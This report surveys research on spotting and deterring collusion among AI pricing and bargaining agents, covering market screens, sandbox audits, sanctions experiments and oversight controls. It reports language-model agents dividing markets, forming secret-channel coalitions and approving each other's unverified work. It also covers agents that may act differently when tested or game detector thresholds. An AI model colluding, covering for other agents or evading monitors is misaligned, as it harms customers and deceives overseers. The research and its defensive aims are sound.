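*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which looks for warning signs, from auditing, which examines a case in depth and produces evidence. It reports that electricity regulators routinely *screen* bids and prices. A screen is a statistical test for warning signs, such as prices that bunch together or several firms that hold back capacity at once.

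Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 20 are collusive. The test catches 90 per cent of the collusive markets and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. It flags 0.9 × 20 = 18 collusive markets and 0.05 × 980 = 49 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are right is

18 / (18 + 49) = 27 per cent

Most flagged markets are innocent because innocent markets far outnumber collusive ones. An authority that fined every flagged market would punish 49 innocent ones. Frequent screening produces even more false alarms. A test with the same error rate, run every five minutes, would raise about 14 a day in a single honest market.

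A second test of the same accuracy, applied only to the 67 flagged markets, would flag about 16 of the 18 collusive ones and two or three of the 49 innocent ones. About 87 per cent of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the two tests together would miss nearly four of the 20 collusive markets. This assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. If a heatwave makes prices set without collusion look suspicious, a second test based on the same prices will probably repeat the error, so the second test needs a different kind of evidence.

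Tests that look at each seller's price level also miss some collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes coordination that shows only when somebody compares sellers, because each seller's own prices look competitive. Suppose two carriers each charge $650 half the time and $750 the other half, and the buyer takes the cheaper offer. If the carriers choose independently, the buyer pays $750 only a quarter of the time and $675 on average. If they always choose the same price, the buyer pays $700 on average, even though each carrier still charges each price half the time.

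Cartel investigators already check whether bids remain correlated after removing the effect of shared influences, such as fuel costs. As with the Australian batteries, such a correlation is a reason to investigate but does not prove collusion.

### Testing the program behind the price

A regulator with access to a pricing program can test how it reacts to a price cut, whereas a human manager can refuse to say how she would have reacted. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) studies an authority that can query a frozen copy of each program, either under disclosure rules or in a *sandbox*, a test environment cut off from the real market.

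The authority checks what each program would do in every market situation, then draws an arrow from each situation to the one that would follow. For the two carriers, a situation could be their last pair of prices. If both charge $1,600, the arrow might lead back to the same pair. If one cuts to $1,599, the arrows might lead to $600 for both and, several steps later, back to $1,600. That path shows how the programs would punish a price cut, even if neither carrier has ever made one in the real market.

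Testing a program in every situation it could face suits programs with a manageable number of situations. A language model's next price may depend on months of notes and messages, so an authority could test only a sample of situations. Lee and Park warn that such tests need a lot of computation and that an agent may change its reasoning when it notices the test. They see statistical checks on market outcomes as a complement, but these may not reveal which agent caused a high price.

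An authority could therefore screen all markets with little effort, run behavioural tests on the programs in the flagged ones, and demand messages and contracts where the programs appear to punish price cuts. Behavioural tests can show how the programs keep prices high, but only the messages and contracts are likely to show whether there was an agreement.

### Public rules and fines for language-model sellers

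Detection deters collusion only if a penalty follows. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two firms run by language models had divided two goods between them. Each firm chooses how much of each good to supply, and a good's price falls as its total supply rises.

The researchers compared three conditions:

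- With no rules, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- With a written ban, their instructions also prohibited collusion and market division, but nobody enforced this.
- With public rules and sanctions, one program looked for suspicious patterns in the quantities and another imposed penalties. Every round, both firms received a notice with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover.

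The public rulebook is called a *governance graph* because it sets out the states a firm can be in, such as warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. Fines rose from 35 to 75 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could sell nothing for a set number of rounds. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits against later fines. The system recorded each step in a log whose entries it could not change or delete.

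The reasoning is that collusion stops paying if

p × S ≥ extra profit per round from collusion

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. At a price of $1,600, each carrier earns $500 more per interval than under competition. If p is 10 per cent, the penalty must cost at least $5,000. A fine of one interval's profit would be enough only if detection were certain, because a competing carrier earns nothing. Longer suspensions or fines that cover past profits can make up for imperfect detection.

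### How much the sanctions helped

The researchers measured how far the two firms had divided the goods between them. For each good, they added the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. For each firm, they divided the standard deviation of its quantities of the two goods by the average of those quantities. They compared both figures with the values that competition would produce, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

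For example, firms in the earlier experiment often ended up selling near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. Under competition, with the same demand and costs, a firm would have sold about 47 and 27. The ratio of the standard deviation of a firm's sales of the two goods to their average is 0.88, compared with 0.27 under competition. That is 224 per cent above the competitive level, and anything more than 150 per cent above it counts as severe.

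The experiment covered three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Public rules and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions reduced the grade in all six pairings but didn't stop the firms from trying to collude. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

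This is good evidence that enforcement works better than a ban alone, but the reason is less clear. The notices contained advice on how to recover as well as the threat of a fine, so some agents may have followed the advice rather than responded to the threat. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, could have separated the two effects.

The detector also monitored the same kind of figures that the researchers used to grade the runs. An agent could learn to keep its market shares inside the limits and still hold back output, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but fines came out of those profits, so the fall doesn't show how much customers gained. The researchers tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, but no condition contained firms known to compete honestly, so the experiment can't show how often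 the detector would punish such firms.

### Collusion inside a cooperating group

Some agents, such as those that divide a mobile cell's capacity, are supposed to cooperate. Nobody sets a price there, so high prices can't reveal collusion. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead look for a subgroup that gains at the others' expense. Their agents shared out hospital resources, software tasks or meeting times.

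An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everybody else's stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is then

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected group

Suppose two operators' agents could each have gained 1 more point, while the other three could each have gained 4. The suspected pair's advantage is the difference, 3 points. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

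The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel and no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, but the message score rose by a point or more in only two. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models. The two measures can also diverge in the other direction, since some agents wrote messages planning to collude and then chose harmless actions.

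The result without instructions is weak, because 11 out of 19 is close to chance. There is a stronger case for checking both actions and messages, since collusion can show up in one but not the other. Nakamura and colleagues also found that a group was more effective when it included the agent that controlled shared supplies, which suggests watching such agents most closely.

The method needs a shared goal that an auditor can calculate, and it assumes that the auditor already knows whom to suspect. It would suit operators that share a radio network better than it would suit competing electricity generators. Five agents form only ten possible pairs, but 100 agents form 4,950, and many innocent pairs would show an advantage by chance.

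Agents shouldn't be left to police each other. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Xinrui Shi and colleagues in which paired agents came to approve each other's work without the required evidence in 93.6 per cent of runs, although a message limit had made that evidence impossible to send.

Agents can keep colluding after the incentive to do so has ended. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used three models to test pairs of agents that had begun to approve unverified work. When the pairs resumed the same task and were told that the reward had ended, they still approved unverified work in 56 to 100 per cent of episodes. Replacing one agent didn't stop the other, but erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour. A neutral party that suspends a colluding seller might therefore also require the seller's firm to reset the agent's memory, after preserving a copy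 as evidence. This proposal is extrapolated from a checking task, because Cahyono's two trial runs in markets gave no usable test.

### A mediator that acts before the bargaining

A mediator could influence which agents firms choose, instead of watching the agents bargain. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model this choice as a separate game. In one example, two firms negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Acting separately, both pick the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which leaves each with a payoff of 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first firm's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm has reason to object.

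The mediator can also offer payments, recommend choices or control what firms learn. Suppose one firm prefers that agents negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a fixed format, but both lose if they choose differently. The mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same option to both. If each firm expects the other to follow the advice, neither gains by ignoring it, and over many tosses each gets its preferred option about half the time.

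Such a mediator could help the supplier, computing provider and carrier in the load-shifting deal, but it doesn't detect collusion and could even organise it. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly judge an outcome by the players' total gain. If the players are two rival sellers, that total excludes their customers, so the mediator would do best by recommending a cartel price. A mediator for competitors would need a goal that includes customers, and an outside body to check that it pursues that goal.

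### Who should see the data?

Data that exposes collusion also helps rivals monitor each other. After Australia's 2025 disclosure reform, the timing of some batteries' bids became more similar.

One answer is to publish bids late. Grid operators under FERC's authority typically wait months and replace bidders' names with codes, although a competitor may recognise an unusually large plant anyway. In the simplest theory, delay alone does little. If a carrier can hide a price cut for k intervals, the two carriers can still sustain the high price as long as

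δᵏ ≥ 1/2

For firms that discount the future at 10 per cent a year, this holds for a delay of up to about seven years. A carrier that suddenly loses every job would also notice without published data. Delay helps more against firms that need to detect small, occasional price cuts. It also helps more against programs that learn by trial and error, because any punishment comes long after the price cut that caused it.

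Publishing only average prices hides one carrier's price cut from the others better in large markets than in small ones. If two carriers' average price is $1,500, the one that charged $1,600 knows the other charged $1,400. With ten carriers, a $200 cut by one lowers the average by only $20, which ordinary changes in demand could hide. Averages also hide much of what an investigator needs, including whose bids moved together.

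If only the regulator sees the bids, rivals learn the least about each other, but nobody else can check the regulator's work. An underfunded or captured regulator could overlook signs of collusion for years, and an outside economist like Eschenbaum would not have the bid data needed to find them.

These options can be combined. The monitor and regulator could receive every bid as it is made, while the public gets broad averages immediately and coded bids after several months. Independent researchers could study the full data under a duty of confidentiality. In markets with only two or three sellers, even the averages may have to be delayed.

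### Controls for agents of different organisations

The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out a broader plan. It distinguishes agents that belong to one organisation, agents whose organisations have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. Bargaining between cloud, telecoms and electricity providers would best fit the second case, for which the researchers propose three layers of controls.

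| Layer | Controls against collusion | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm | Fixed message formats; checks on messages, reasoning and other outputs; tests of whether an agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching | Human approval of large or irreversible deals |
| Agreement between the firms | A duty to adopt these controls and share monitoring data | Common definitions, joint tests, incident reports and rules for disputes |
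| Shared technical system | Checks for synchronised prices and bids across all agents, with automatic pauses | Verified identities, signed tamper-evident logs, and time to cancel a deal |

The second layer is essential because a firm usually profits when its agent colludes, so it has little reason to look for collusion voluntarily. The monitoring data should go to a neutral party, because competitors that read the reasoning of each other's agents would learn information that competition law requires them to keep private. Reid and colleagues also warn against training agents to avoid the signs used by a message monitor, because this could teach them to collude in less visible ways.

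Automatic pauses, or *circuit breakers*, are the riskiest item on the list. At the error rates in the screening example, nearly three-quarters of the markets they stopped would be free of collusion. Suspending several generators' agents during a heatwave could also cause a shortage. An electricity market could instead replace the suspected agents' bids with ones based on estimated costs, so the plants keep running while somebody investigates.

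Firms also need to know what the rules forbid, but an agent that knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their rulebook public, whereas Reid and colleagues recommend secret triggers for circuit breakers that protect shared resources. A neutral party could publish the prohibited conduct and the penalties but keep the numerical thresholds secret. If it posted a commitment to those thresholds in advance, as bidders can do with sealed offers, it could later prove that it hadn't changed them to catch or spare a particular firm.
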